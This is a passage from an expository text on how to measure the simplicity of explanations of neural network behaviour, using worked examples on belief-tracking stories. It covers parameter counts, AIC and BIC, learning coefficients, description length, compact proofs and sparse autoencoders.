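In practice, researchers trade accuracy against simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend a method called compact proofs that makes this trade-off explicit. Researchers use their explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. If they have only the trace, they must run the network on every input, which gives an exact figure but the longest proof. A good account of the mechanism gives a shorter proof with a figure that is still close to the true accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to do this for much larger models. The method also helps only if the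 explanation is faithful, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that reached apparently valid but incompatible accounts of how a network did the same algorithmic task.

### Three accounts of a correct answer

Suppose a model gets all three questions about Ann's keys right. One testable word-association account is that the model finds where the story first mentions the person asked about and names the next place mentioned. This gives "drawer" for Ann and "shelf" for Ben, but it wrongly gives "drawer" in the glass-door version. To match the model's accuracy, the account needs an extra clause, such as "unless the person is watching, in which case name the last place". It will need further clauses if we add stories in which Ben phones Ann or leaves her a note.

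On a belief-tracking account, the model keeps a record of where each person last saw the keys or heard they were, and answers from the record of the person in the question. This account explains every version so far, including the phone call and the note, without additions.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked inside models to see whether they solve such problems systematically or by superficial association. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container, and asked the models what one character believes a container holds. In some stories neither character knows what the other does, and in others a sentence states who can observe whom. The prompt told the models to answer "unknown" when the character could not know. The main model studied was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose weights Meta has released.

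They found a recurring operation that they call a lookback. As the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. At each drink word, it stores copies of the markers for the character and container that go with that drink. To answer a question, the model combines the markers for the character and container in the question. Attention then finds the drink position with matching markers and retrieves the drink's own marker, for example "second". A further lookback uses this marker to fetch the drink word itself. If the story includes a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", another marker represents that relation, and the model uses it to retrieve information about Carla when the question is about Bob.

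The main evidence comes from copying internal states between runs. Suppose the original story has Bob filling a bottle with beer and then Carla filling a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The altered story puts Carla and her cup first and changes the drinks, so that the correct answer is "tea". The researchers ran the model on both and copied the state at the last token of the altered prompt into the run on the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, which suggests that the state already contained the drink. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. This makes sense if the state at those layers stood for "the drink that came first", since beer comes first in the original story.

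The "beer" result is hard to explain by word association. If the model had simply gone from the wording to an associated word, copying the state should have made it answer "tea" or changed nothing. However, the experiments used only cases that the model had answered correctly, so they do not explain its mistakes. The characters in them are sometimes ignorant of what a container holds, but they are never mistaken about it, as Ann is about where her keys are. Prakash and colleagues do report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, an existing collection of stories for testing theory of mind.

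A sceptic could also say that much of this has little to do with belief. Carla believes her own cup contains what she put there, so a model could answer by looking up who did what to which container. This is harder to argue for the stories about who can observe whom, because there the answer depends on what one character saw another do.

Whether the lookback mechanism competes with the belief-tracking account depends on the level at which that account is stated. If it means only that the model's answers follow what each character could know, it describes what the model computes, and lookbacks are a way of computing it. If it means that the model updates a separate record for each character as the story proceeds, it is a rival algorithm, because in the mechanism that Prakash and colleagues describe, the model stores what happened and works out the answer when asked.

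Theory simplicity and mechanism simplicity favour different accounts:

| Account | As a statement | As a process |
|---|---|---|
| Word association | Shortest for the original story alone, but longer with each new way in which Ann could find out | One search of the text, plus a stored exception for each special case |
| Belief tracking with running records | One sentence for every version | A record for every person and object, updated at every event |
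| Lookback | Longest, with several technical terms | Two lookbacks, and one more when the story states who can observe whom |

The belief-tracking sentence is short partly because its readers already know what seeing, hearing and being told are. A programmer who had to spell out how to recognise each of these in a text would need far more than a sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by defining an explanation's description length relative to a background theory. Belief tracking is easily the shorter explanation if the background includes everyday psychology, but the lookback account may be shorter if the background includes only the vocabulary of attention and layers.

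Belief tracking with running records is probably the most demanding process for long stories. With five people and ten objects it needs up to 50 records, most of which will not be used to answer any question. The lookback mechanism avoids this, and Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why training would produce it, since a model that reads from left to right processes the story before it reaches the question. They also think that models use lookbacks for many tasks besides questions about belief. If so, the whole mechanism is fairly elaborate, but answering questions about Ann may add very little to what the model already has. Anyone who ranks the accounts by mechanism has to decide whether to count the whole mechanism or only what these questions add.

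## Measuring by number of parameters

Statisticians usually treat the explanation with fewer parameters, or adjustable numbers, as the simpler one. They penalise extra parameters because these nearly always improve the fit, even when they bring the explanation no closer to the truth. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, note that one can often "improve" an explanation by adding parameters, exceptions and mechanisms. A straight line has two parameters and will miss most of ten scattered points. A curve with ten parameters can pass through all ten, but it also fits the measurement errors, so it will probably miss an eleventh.

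Two common formulas put a price on each parameter. They are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and in both a lower score is better:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

In these formulas, k is the number of parameters the account fits to the data, n is the number of observations, and ln is the natural logarithm. L is the likelihood, the probability the account gives to the observed data when its parameters have their best-fitting values.

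AIC estimates how well an account would predict new data from the same source. An account fits the data used to set its parameters better than it will fit new data, and under standard assumptions the excess in ln L averages about k. BIC instead approximates the evidence for an account, which is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all the values its parameters might have had before anyone saw the data. Extra parameters spread an account's probability over more possible outcomes, so they lower this average unless they improve the fit substantially.

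Suppose a language model answers 200 questions like the one about Ann's keys, 50 for each of four kinds of story. The person is away when the keys move, watches through a glass door, gets a phone call about it, or finds a note. On account A, the model works out where the person thinks the keys are, and it slips at the same rate throughout. On account B, it has a separate habit for each kind of story, and each habit has its own error rate. A has one parameter and B has four. Invented but plausible figures give these scores:

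| Account | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one rule, one error rate | 1 | −60 | 122 | 125.3 |
| B: four habits, four error rates | 4 | −54 | 116 | 129.2 |

B is the better account by AIC, and A is better by BIC. B has three more parameters than A and improves ln L by 6. The AIC penalty is 2 per parameter regardless of the amount of data, so B scores better if it improves ln L by more than 3. The BIC penalty per parameter is ln 200, about 5.3, for 200 answers, which raises the threshold to about 8. If 400 answers showed the same pattern, the improvement would be about 12 and the BIC threshold only about 9, so B would be better by both formulas. Anyone who reports such a ranking therefore has to state the formula and the amount of data.

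By BIC, belief tracking is a simpler explanation than four separate habits, though many people would call the habits the lower one. One reason for the mismatch is that k counts only the adjustable parts of an account. Account A relies on the idea of what a person thinks, but that idea adds nothing to k. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accordingly class both formulas as measures of parsimony, not concision.

### The theory's parameters and the machine's

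AIC and BIC count the parameters of the theory, not those of the machine it describes. If the model in the example were Llama-3-70B-Instruct, A would still have one parameter and B four, although the network has about 70 billion. Setting k to 70 billion for both accounts would add 140 billion to each AIC score, so the scores would differ only because of fit. The account with more exceptions would then be preferred whenever it fitted even slightly better, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

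Two accounts of the same network share its total number of parameters, so that number cannot rank them. The accounts may still differ on how much of the network the behaviour uses. Comparing mechanisms by size therefore requires a count of the parameters that contribute to the behaviour, which researchers call effective parameters.

### Why the raw count misleads

The number of parameters is a poor guide to complexity even between different networks. In many experiments, as a model gains parameters, its error on unseen cases falls, rises, and then falls again once the model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which they explained by the model starting to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to this "double descent" in 2019, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*,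 traces it back to at least 1989 and points out that simple linear models show it too.

Wilson calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity". His example is a polynomial with terms up to the 15th power, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalty keeps the higher terms near zero and the fit uses about two of its sixteen coefficients. It uses more when the data are more complicated. In his tests, the penalised curve did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-power curve, on every problem and at every amount of data.

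Wilson thinks something similar happens in large networks without such an explicit penalty. Once many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, adding parameters increases the share of those settings that are simple, so training is more likely to find a simple one. He reports that larger networks often take up less memory after compression than smaller ones trained on the same task, though he considers the reason an open question.

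*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) proposes replacing the raw parameter count with effective dimensionality, which depends on how steeply the loss rises in each direction away from the trained parameters. A direction with curvature h counts as h/(h + α), where α is a fixed constant. With α = 1, three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 count as 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so a model with these three parameters has an effective dimensionality of 1.5. Wilson shows that in a standard image-recognition network, effective dimensionality rises with the network's width until the network can fit its training data, then falls along with the error on unseen images.

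Other work has tied double descent more closely to how people count parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that the raw number of parameters combines two kinds of complexity, and that the number of effective parameters can differ between training cases and new ones. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the second descent should not appear when engineers stop training early, as they often do. That makes double descent less important in practice, but it does not justify using the raw count.

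Wilson acknowledges a weakness of effective dimensionality. One can rewrite a network's parameters so that the curvatures change but every output stays the same. Two descriptions of essentially the same network can then have different complexities.

### The learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a measure that avoids this problem as part of singular learning theory. A tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b has two parameters, but the data determine only their product. If the correct product is 6, then a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 are both right, as are endlessly many other settings. Large networks have many redundancies of this sort, and the usual derivation of BIC assumes that there are none.

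Watanabe's theory measures how much room there is around a good setting. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε<sup>λ</sup>

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. In some cases the formula has a further logarithmic factor. For an ordinary model with k parameters and no redundancy, λ is k/2. For the network that multiplies by a and b it is 1/2, the value for a model with one parameter.

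*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples with two parameters each. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the coefficient λ is 1, and making the tolerance 16 times stricter shrinks the area of settings that meet it 16-fold. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same change only about halves the area. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings do almost equally well, so the parameters need not be very precise.

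The coefficient also takes the place of half the parameter count in the formula for evidence:

−ln(evidence) ≈ −ln L + λ ln n

Doubling both sides gives 2λ ln n − 2 ln L, which is BIC with 2λ in place of k. We can therefore read 2λ as a network's effective number of parameters. Lau and colleagues adapted the coefficient to the region around a particular trained network and proved that smoothly reparameterizing the network does not change the adapted coefficient.

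Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for most networks, so researchers estimate it. They start at the trained parameters w\* and take many small steps, each of which combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards w\* and some random noise. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w\*)

For example, if n is 10,000 and the loss rises from 0.10 to an average of 0.15, the estimate is about 54, or roughly 109 effective parameters. If moving to nearby parameter values hardly raises the loss, the estimate is low.

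Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together and are among the few networks whose true coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. In an image-recognition network, training settings that led to better accuracy on new images also gave lower estimates, even where the training loss was about zero for all the runs. Lau and colleagues had no true values for checking these estimates, so they recommend comparing only networks that are alike in most other respects.

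### Does a lower coefficient mean a more compressible network?

If a low coefficient means that the parameters need little precision, rounding them coarsely should do little harm. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. They rounded every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. This is a loose tolerance, since a rise of 0.5 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.6.

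Models with higher estimated coefficients needed more values. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the relation was very close to a straight line (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), though only over selected stretches of training. The high R² is weaker evidence of a link than it appears, because the estimated coefficient and the number of values needed both tend to rise during training, so they would also correlate with anything else that grew steadily over that time.

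Two other kinds of compression gave less clear results. Replacing large matrices with products of smaller ones mostly showed the expected pattern, but it levelled off late in the training of the largest model. When the researchers switched off attention heads at random and briefly retrained the model, the results were too erratic to compare with the coefficient. It is also uncertain how compressibility relates to success on new cases. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) still consider it a central question which notion of compression, if any, explains that success.

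The estimates may be far from the true values. Urdshals and colleagues obtained figures in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they consider these figures unrealistic. The estimates also changed with the estimator's settings, and the value that theory recommends for one important setting was too unstable to use. The researchers therefore kept the settings fixed and compared saved copies of the same model.

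Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the existing proofs that such sampling methods work rest on assumptions that neural networks probably violate. Of the five methods they compared on deep linear networks, the most accurate adjusts its step size separately for each parameter. Exact formulas for the local learning coefficient are scarce outside special cases, even for networks with three layers, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026).

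### Using the coefficient to rank explanations

An ordinary statistical model with k parameters has a coefficient of k/2 on any data, but a neural network's coefficient depends on the data. For example, parameters that matter only for French add nothing to the coefficient if the researcher measures it on English text. A researcher explaining the answers about Ann's keys would get different coefficients from stories of that kind and from a broad sample of the training text. The stories match the target behaviour better, but any report of the coefficient should state which data the researcher used.

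A harder problem is that the coefficient describes a whole network at one setting of its parameters, so if account A and account B concern the same network, they share its learning coefficient just as they share its raw parameter count. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) partly solves this by varying only the parameters of one component and measuring the loss on only one kind of data. In a small language model, disturbing certain first-layer heads that help to predict common phrases raised the loss on computer code much less than disturbing the induction heads did.

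If a network contains both the suspected memorizing and generalizing circuits, a researcher could use this method to score each separately. Usually, though, one of the two rival accounts is false, and the network lacks the circuit that account describes. The researcher would then have to find or train another network that does work that way, and compare the two networks.

One network before and after grokking can be such a pair. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small two-layer networks on the same kind of addition-with-remainder task that Nanda and colleagues used. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak while the networks still did badly on new cases, then fell as they began to succeed. By this measure, the general method is lower than memorization.

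That conclusion rests on the measurements, because the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived do not settle the order. For one of their networks, which has 1,024 hidden units and works with remainders after division by 53, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for memorization and about 81,000 for a typical general solution. The general solution falls below 27,000 only if it uses fewer than about a third of the units. Cullen and colleagues allow for this and present the 81,000 as a reference value. The two numbers are also not strictly comparable, because the memorization formula assumes the first layer is frozen.

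The final coefficient also grew in proportion to the width of the network, even though networks of every width learned to handle new cases. A general method in a wide network could therefore score higher than memorization in a narrow one, so a fair comparison needs networks of the same size.

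## Measuring by description length

AIC and BIC penalise an explanation for its adjustable numbers but not for the complexity of the idea behind it. Description length counts both. It is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write out the whole explanation, plus the bits needed to state whatever the explanation gets wrong. By this measure, the explanation with the smaller total is lower.

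### The shortest program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure how complicated a thing is, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff recount in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (2004). They took the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, now called its Kolmogorov complexity. For a programming language U and an output x,

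K<sub>U</sub>(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has a low complexity, because a short program prints it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than contain the whole list. Short programs are also scarce. Fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> programs are shorter than n bits, so at least one string of n digits has no program shorter than itself.

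Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, trace this to the halting problem, because no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. In practice people can only look for shorter programs. The length someone assigns to a psychological explanation is therefore an upper limit, and someone else might state the same explanation in fewer bits.

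### A rule and its exceptions

In 1978 the statistician Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a practical method, the minimum description length principle. In its simplest form, one chooses the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D given H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) writes the second term as −log P(D given H). With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with probability 1/8 under the hypothesis takes 3 bits to state, and a certain outcome takes none.

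Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, give a small example in which someone hears "Hi! Bye! Hi! Bye!" without end. Under the hypothesis that the two words come at random with equal probability, each word takes one bit to encode. The hypothesis that the language has a single sentence, "Hi! Bye!", takes slightly more bits to state, but the words then need no further bits.

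We can count bits in a similar way for the stories about Ann's keys. Suppose a language model has answered a batch of them, always with "drawer" or "shelf". On the lean account, the model names the place where the person left the keys. The richer account adds what the model does if the person watches through a door, gets a phone call or finds a note. Both accounts use the same vocabulary of 1,024 terms, so each term takes 10 bits. The lean account needs 4 terms, or 40 bits, and the richer one needs 12 terms, or 120 bits.

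Because there are only two possible answers, one can correct an account by listing which answers it gets wrong. There are 161,700 ways to pick 3 answers out of 100, and singling out one of them takes log<sub>2</sub> 161,700, or about 17 bits. With invented but plausible numbers of exceptions, the totals are:

| Answers | Account | Exceptions | Bits for the account | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
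|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Lean | 3 | 40 | 17 | 57 |
| 100 | Richer | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 1,000 | Lean | 30 | 40 | 191 | 231 |
| 1,000 | Richer | 5 | 120 | 43 | 163 |

(One also has to state how many exceptions there are, but that costs the same few bits for either account.)

The lean account is lower on 100 answers and higher on 1,000, although the model has not changed. The total description length includes the account only once but grows with each exception. At these error rates, the ranking reverses somewhere between 400 and 600 answers. The BIC ranking also reversed when the number of answers went from 200 to 400.

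Hsu and Chater estimated how many years of English a learner would need to hear before adding various restrictions to the grammar shortened the total description. One such restriction allows "he's taller than she is" but forbids "he is taller than she's". Their estimates ranged from a few months to more than a lifetime, depending on the restriction. The estimates also depend on the grammar notation Hsu and Chater chose and on their use of collections of adult speech and writing in place of what a child hears, so Hsu and colleagues call them suggestive.

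Description length also gives a reason to trust short accounts, which most meanings of "lower" do not. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the argument for rules that predict outputs from inputs. At most 2<sup>k</sup> rules can have a description of k bits or fewer, so there are at most about a trillion rules of 40 bits or fewer, but 100 two-way questions can be answered in 2<sup>100</sup> ways. If the answers were coin tosses, the chance that any of those rules would fit them all is below one in a billion billion. A 40-bit rule that fits them all has therefore almost certainly captured a real pattern, and it should do well on further stories from the same source.

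The argument requires the researcher to choose a language before looking at the answers, since otherwise they could invent one in which the right list of answers has a short name. It also concerns only how well a rule predicts the answers, not whether the model follows the rule.

### How much the language matters

The figures of 40 and 120 bits depend on the choice of vocabulary. If one of the 1,024 terms had meant "where the person believes the thing to be", the richer account might have needed only 4 terms instead of 12. Its total for 100 answers would then have been 40 bits, compared with 57 for the lean account.

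The usual answer to this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two programming languages that can express every computation, there is a constant C such that, for every x,

|K<sub>1</sub>(x) − K<sub>2</sub>(x)| < C

where K<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>2</sub> are the complexities in the two languages. To prove it, one writes in the first language an interpreter, meaning a program that runs programs written in the second. Put in front of the shortest second-language program for x, the interpreter makes a first-language program for x. The extra length is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with the languages exchanged.

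The constant stops mattering once the strings are long enough, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) remarks in comparing Lisp and Python. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, and he accepted that because he was thinking of long texts like *War and Peace*. The two accounts of the keys stories differ by only 80 bits, so a constant in the hundreds could easily reverse their order.

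Delahaye and Zenil show that such reversals are always possible. If one string is simpler than another in one language, someone can build a second language in which it is more complex. This works by building the complexity into the language itself, for instance by making a very short code word stand for a long program.

They looked for a way to single out "natural" languages, starting from the fact that many randomly chosen programs will print a string that has a short program. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines (simple abstract computers) of a certain small size, and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to their neighbours. After they grouped strings that are mirror images or negatives of each other, the ranking of three-digit strings was the same for both kinds of machine. This is mildly encouraging, but three-digit strings are far simpler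 than theories of what a language model does.

More data can outweigh the constant if one account fits better than the other. At the error rates in the table, the richer account saves about 0.15 bits per answer, so even in a language that made it 300 bits longer, some 2,000 further answers would make up the difference. If two accounts predict every answer equally well, the data take the same number of bits to encode under both, however many answers are collected. The ranking then depends entirely on L(H), the part that the choice of language affects. This is common when the dispute is about mechanism, as with running records and lookbacks. The best a researcher can do is choose the vocabulary in advance, report it, and check whether the ranking holds in a second one.

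### "Wants" as a single word

Vocabulary matters most when one account refers to goals. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) scored two kinds of description of the same behaviour, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between physical and intentional explanations. A "device" description lists which output follows which input. An "agent" description names a goal, and a planning procedure works out what a nearly rational agent would do to achieve it.

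Their test used a triangle that moves around a small maze with four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as a device, its next move depends on its last move and on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or a balloon). If it is described as an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes errs. The score is −ln P(path), the length of the path's description in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

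When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was shorter, at 18.0 nats against 37.5 for the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was shorter, at 11.3 against 18.2. In a third run the triangle set off towards one balloon, turned round and went to another. The device description took 64.5 nats and the agent description 92.1, because a triangle with one fixed goal would have had to make many mistakes to follow that path. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent description include changes of goal, it fell to 30.3 nats for the same path, less than half the length of the device description.

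The agent descriptions are short partly because they leave out the length of the planning program. Naming one of four balloons takes 2 bits, while a full table of the triangle's reactions has 24 entries with four possible moves each, which takes 48 bits. But if the language has no word for "wants", one must first write out a planning program, which might take, say, 300 bits. Describing the triangle by its goal then takes 302 bits, compared with 48 for the table. Ten such triangles, each with its own goal, can share one planner, so the goal descriptions total 320 bits and the tables 480. Adding "wants" to the vocabulary is therefore justified by the many behaviours it helps explain, and is hard to justify on grounds of length when there is only one.

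Orseau and colleagues saw a related risk in a version of their method that also counts computing time. If planning adds no penalty, the method may classify nearly everything as an agent, so they suggested counting the length of the goal twice. They also point out that a thermostat is about equally easy to describe as a mechanism or as an agent. By contrast, the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo could play well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

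A goal-based account can be short and still absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an account of someone's behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. They asked whether the shortest pair that reproduces the behaviour would reveal what the person really wants, and found that the shortest pairs include empty ones. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it and produces the behaviour directly. In another, the reward is for doing whatever the person does, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.

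Worse, reversing both halves of any pair leaves the behaviour the same and adds very little length. "The triangle wants the magenta balloon and chooses the best moves" is hardly shorter than "the triangle wants to avoid the magenta balloon and chooses the worst moves". Orseau and colleagues did not face this problem because they allowed only four goals, each to reach a balloon. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes a reasonable programming language, and they admit that a contrived language could make any favoured pair the shortest. They conclude that people who agree about each other's wants must share assumptions beyond the observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

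### Describing the inside of a network

A network's parameters are awkward to put into the two-part formula because classical description-length theory, like the usual derivation of BIC, assumes that no parameters are redundant. Urdshals and colleagues worked out a version without this assumption. Another approach leaves the network out of the message. A learner receives the data in order and predicts each item from the earlier ones. The total number of bits needed to encode the data using these predictions is called the prequential code length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends this approach for studying how existing networks respond to further training, because it doesn't require writing down the model.

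Someone who received such a message could repeat the training and recover the network, so the code should in some sense contain a description of the network. Yang and colleagues made this precise. Apart from a correction term, the learner's excess code length during training is an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters, measured against the parameters the training procedure tends to produce. The training procedure thus replaces a language chosen by an observer. But the method gives one figure for a whole network, so, like the learning coefficient, it cannot rank two accounts of the same network.

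For that, one has to describe something inside the network in two different ways. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, did this for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each list of internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Researchers usually train it to use as few entries as possible at a time, because they expect such descriptions to be easier to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagined sending the internal numbers to a friend in two parts. One part states, for each token, which entries are active and how strongly. The other is the dictionary itself, which the sender transmits only once. For each token, the first part takes at most about

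number active × (bits per strength + log<sub>2</sub> of dictionary size)

A published dictionary for GPT-2, an early language model, has 25,000 entries, with 65 active at a time. Using 7 bits for the strength of each active entry, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 internal numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, but this comparison favours the dictionary, which recovers only 93 per cent of the variation in those numbers. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the description length for that at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied where their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the published dictionary's 1,405.

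These figures also leave out the size of the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, GPT-2's dictionary would take about 134 million bits. It saves about 4,000 bits per token, so it shortens the total description only after roughly 34,000 tokens, or about 170 stories of 200 tokens each. For three stories about Ann's keys, listing the raw numbers would be shorter.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on images of handwritten digits rather than on a network's activity. They brought each one to the same accuracy and calculated its description length. Small dictionaries with many active entries contained dots and fragments. Large ones with few active entries contained what looked like whole digits copied from the collection. The shortest descriptions came from dictionaries in between, whose entries were pen strokes that several digits share. In this case, description length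 ranked reusable parts below memorized examples, whereas the usual preference for few active entries would have favoured the memorized examples.

Description length also gives a rule for when to add a combined feature. Suppose features A and B are each present 10 per cent of the time. One can replace them with three entries, "A alone", "B alone" and "both", which always lowers the average number of active entries. If A and B are independent, the three entries need slightly more bits (0.954 against 0.938), so the split is not worthwhile. If they occur together 8 per cent of the time, the three entries need only 0.685 bits, and the split is worthwhile. This rule does not determine how many features a network really has.

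A short description of a network's internal numbers may not be a short description of its computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a method called VPD, which splits a network's parameters into components and looks for the shortest list of components that matter for a given input. The paper argues that researchers ultimately want a short account of the steps from input to output, and calls the description length of the parameters in use "merely a proxy measure".

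### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

The method of compact proofs comes closer to measuring the computation itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend it for grading explanations, however researchers arrived at them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to 151 tiny transformers that each had a single attention head. Each model's task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The researchers found that the head attends far more to larger numbers than to smaller ones (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copies what it attends to.

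They then wrote 102 strategies for proving that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Three of the strategies show the pattern, with figures averaged over the 151 models:

| Strategy | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
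| Cubic | The network's division into three paths, so that inputs with at most three different numbers suffice | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole mechanism | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one and loses another 25 points. Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers that must be measured under each strategy, which are in effect the explanation's parameters. There are about a billion for brute force, about 16,000 for the cubic strategy and about 8,000 for the sub-cubic.

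Here, the proven accuracy measures how well an explanation fits, as the exceptions do in the two-part code, since a false account of the mechanism would prove little. But the two-part code measures both the explanation and its exceptions in bits, so they can be added, whereas operations and percentages have no common unit. Anyone using this method to judge which of two explanations is lower must therefore first decide how much accuracy to require. Of the three strategies, brute force is the only one that proves 99 per cent, the cubic is the shortest that proves 90 per cent, and the sub-cubic is the shortest that proves 60 per cent.

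A correct explanation may also score badly. Each part of a network contains small irregularities that look like noise, and if nobody knows how they combine, the proof has to allow for the worst combination. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the matrices that determine where the head attends, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that in larger networks there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. Even in the tiny models, they could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying. They did find some evidence that more accurate explanations score better. Among proofs of the same type, models whose attention fitted the simplified explanation more closely got better guarantees, but the clearest trend explained only 41 per cent of the variation.

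*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as the general standard for improving explanations of networks, with measures of faithfulness and complexity as practical substitutes. It gives a condition under which a simpler representation is guaranteed to yield a better explanation. This covers only how researchers divide a network into parts. The paper leaves describing what the parts do, and checking those descriptions, to separate work. Whoever describes the parts has to choose whether to use words such as "believes" and "wants".

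## Counting posited representations

One can also rank explanations by counting the internal representations each one posits. An explanation that posits more of them would rank higher, and the lowest would posit none and link every input directly to an output. But animal psychologists noticed long ago that an explanation without inner states can be more complicated than one that includes them.

### When an inner state saves links

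In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller illustrated this with thirsty rats. A rat drinks more water if it has gone without for some hours, eaten dry food or had an injection of salt solution. Each of these also makes it press a lever for water more often and tolerate more bitter quinine in the water. An explanation without inner states needs nine links, one from each of the three causes to each of the three effects. If all three causes act by making the rat thirsty, the explanation needs only six, three leading into thirst and three leading out of it. Psychologists call a state like thirst an intervening variable.

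Linking each of m causes directly to each of n effects takes m × n links, while linking them through the inner state takes m + n. With ten causes and ten effects, that is 100 links against 20. With two of each, both approaches take four links, and with only one cause or one effect, the inner state adds a link.

Positing thirst also leads to a prediction that positing nine separate links does not. Suppose dry food makes a rat twice as thirsty as the injection does, and each response grows in proportion to thirst. Dry food should then have twice the effect on all three responses, whereas separate links would allow any pattern. Sober points out that observing one stimulus and one response cannot reveal whether a state lies between them, but observing two responses might. If some rats both drink more and press more than others given the same treatment, something inside them probably affects both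 responses.

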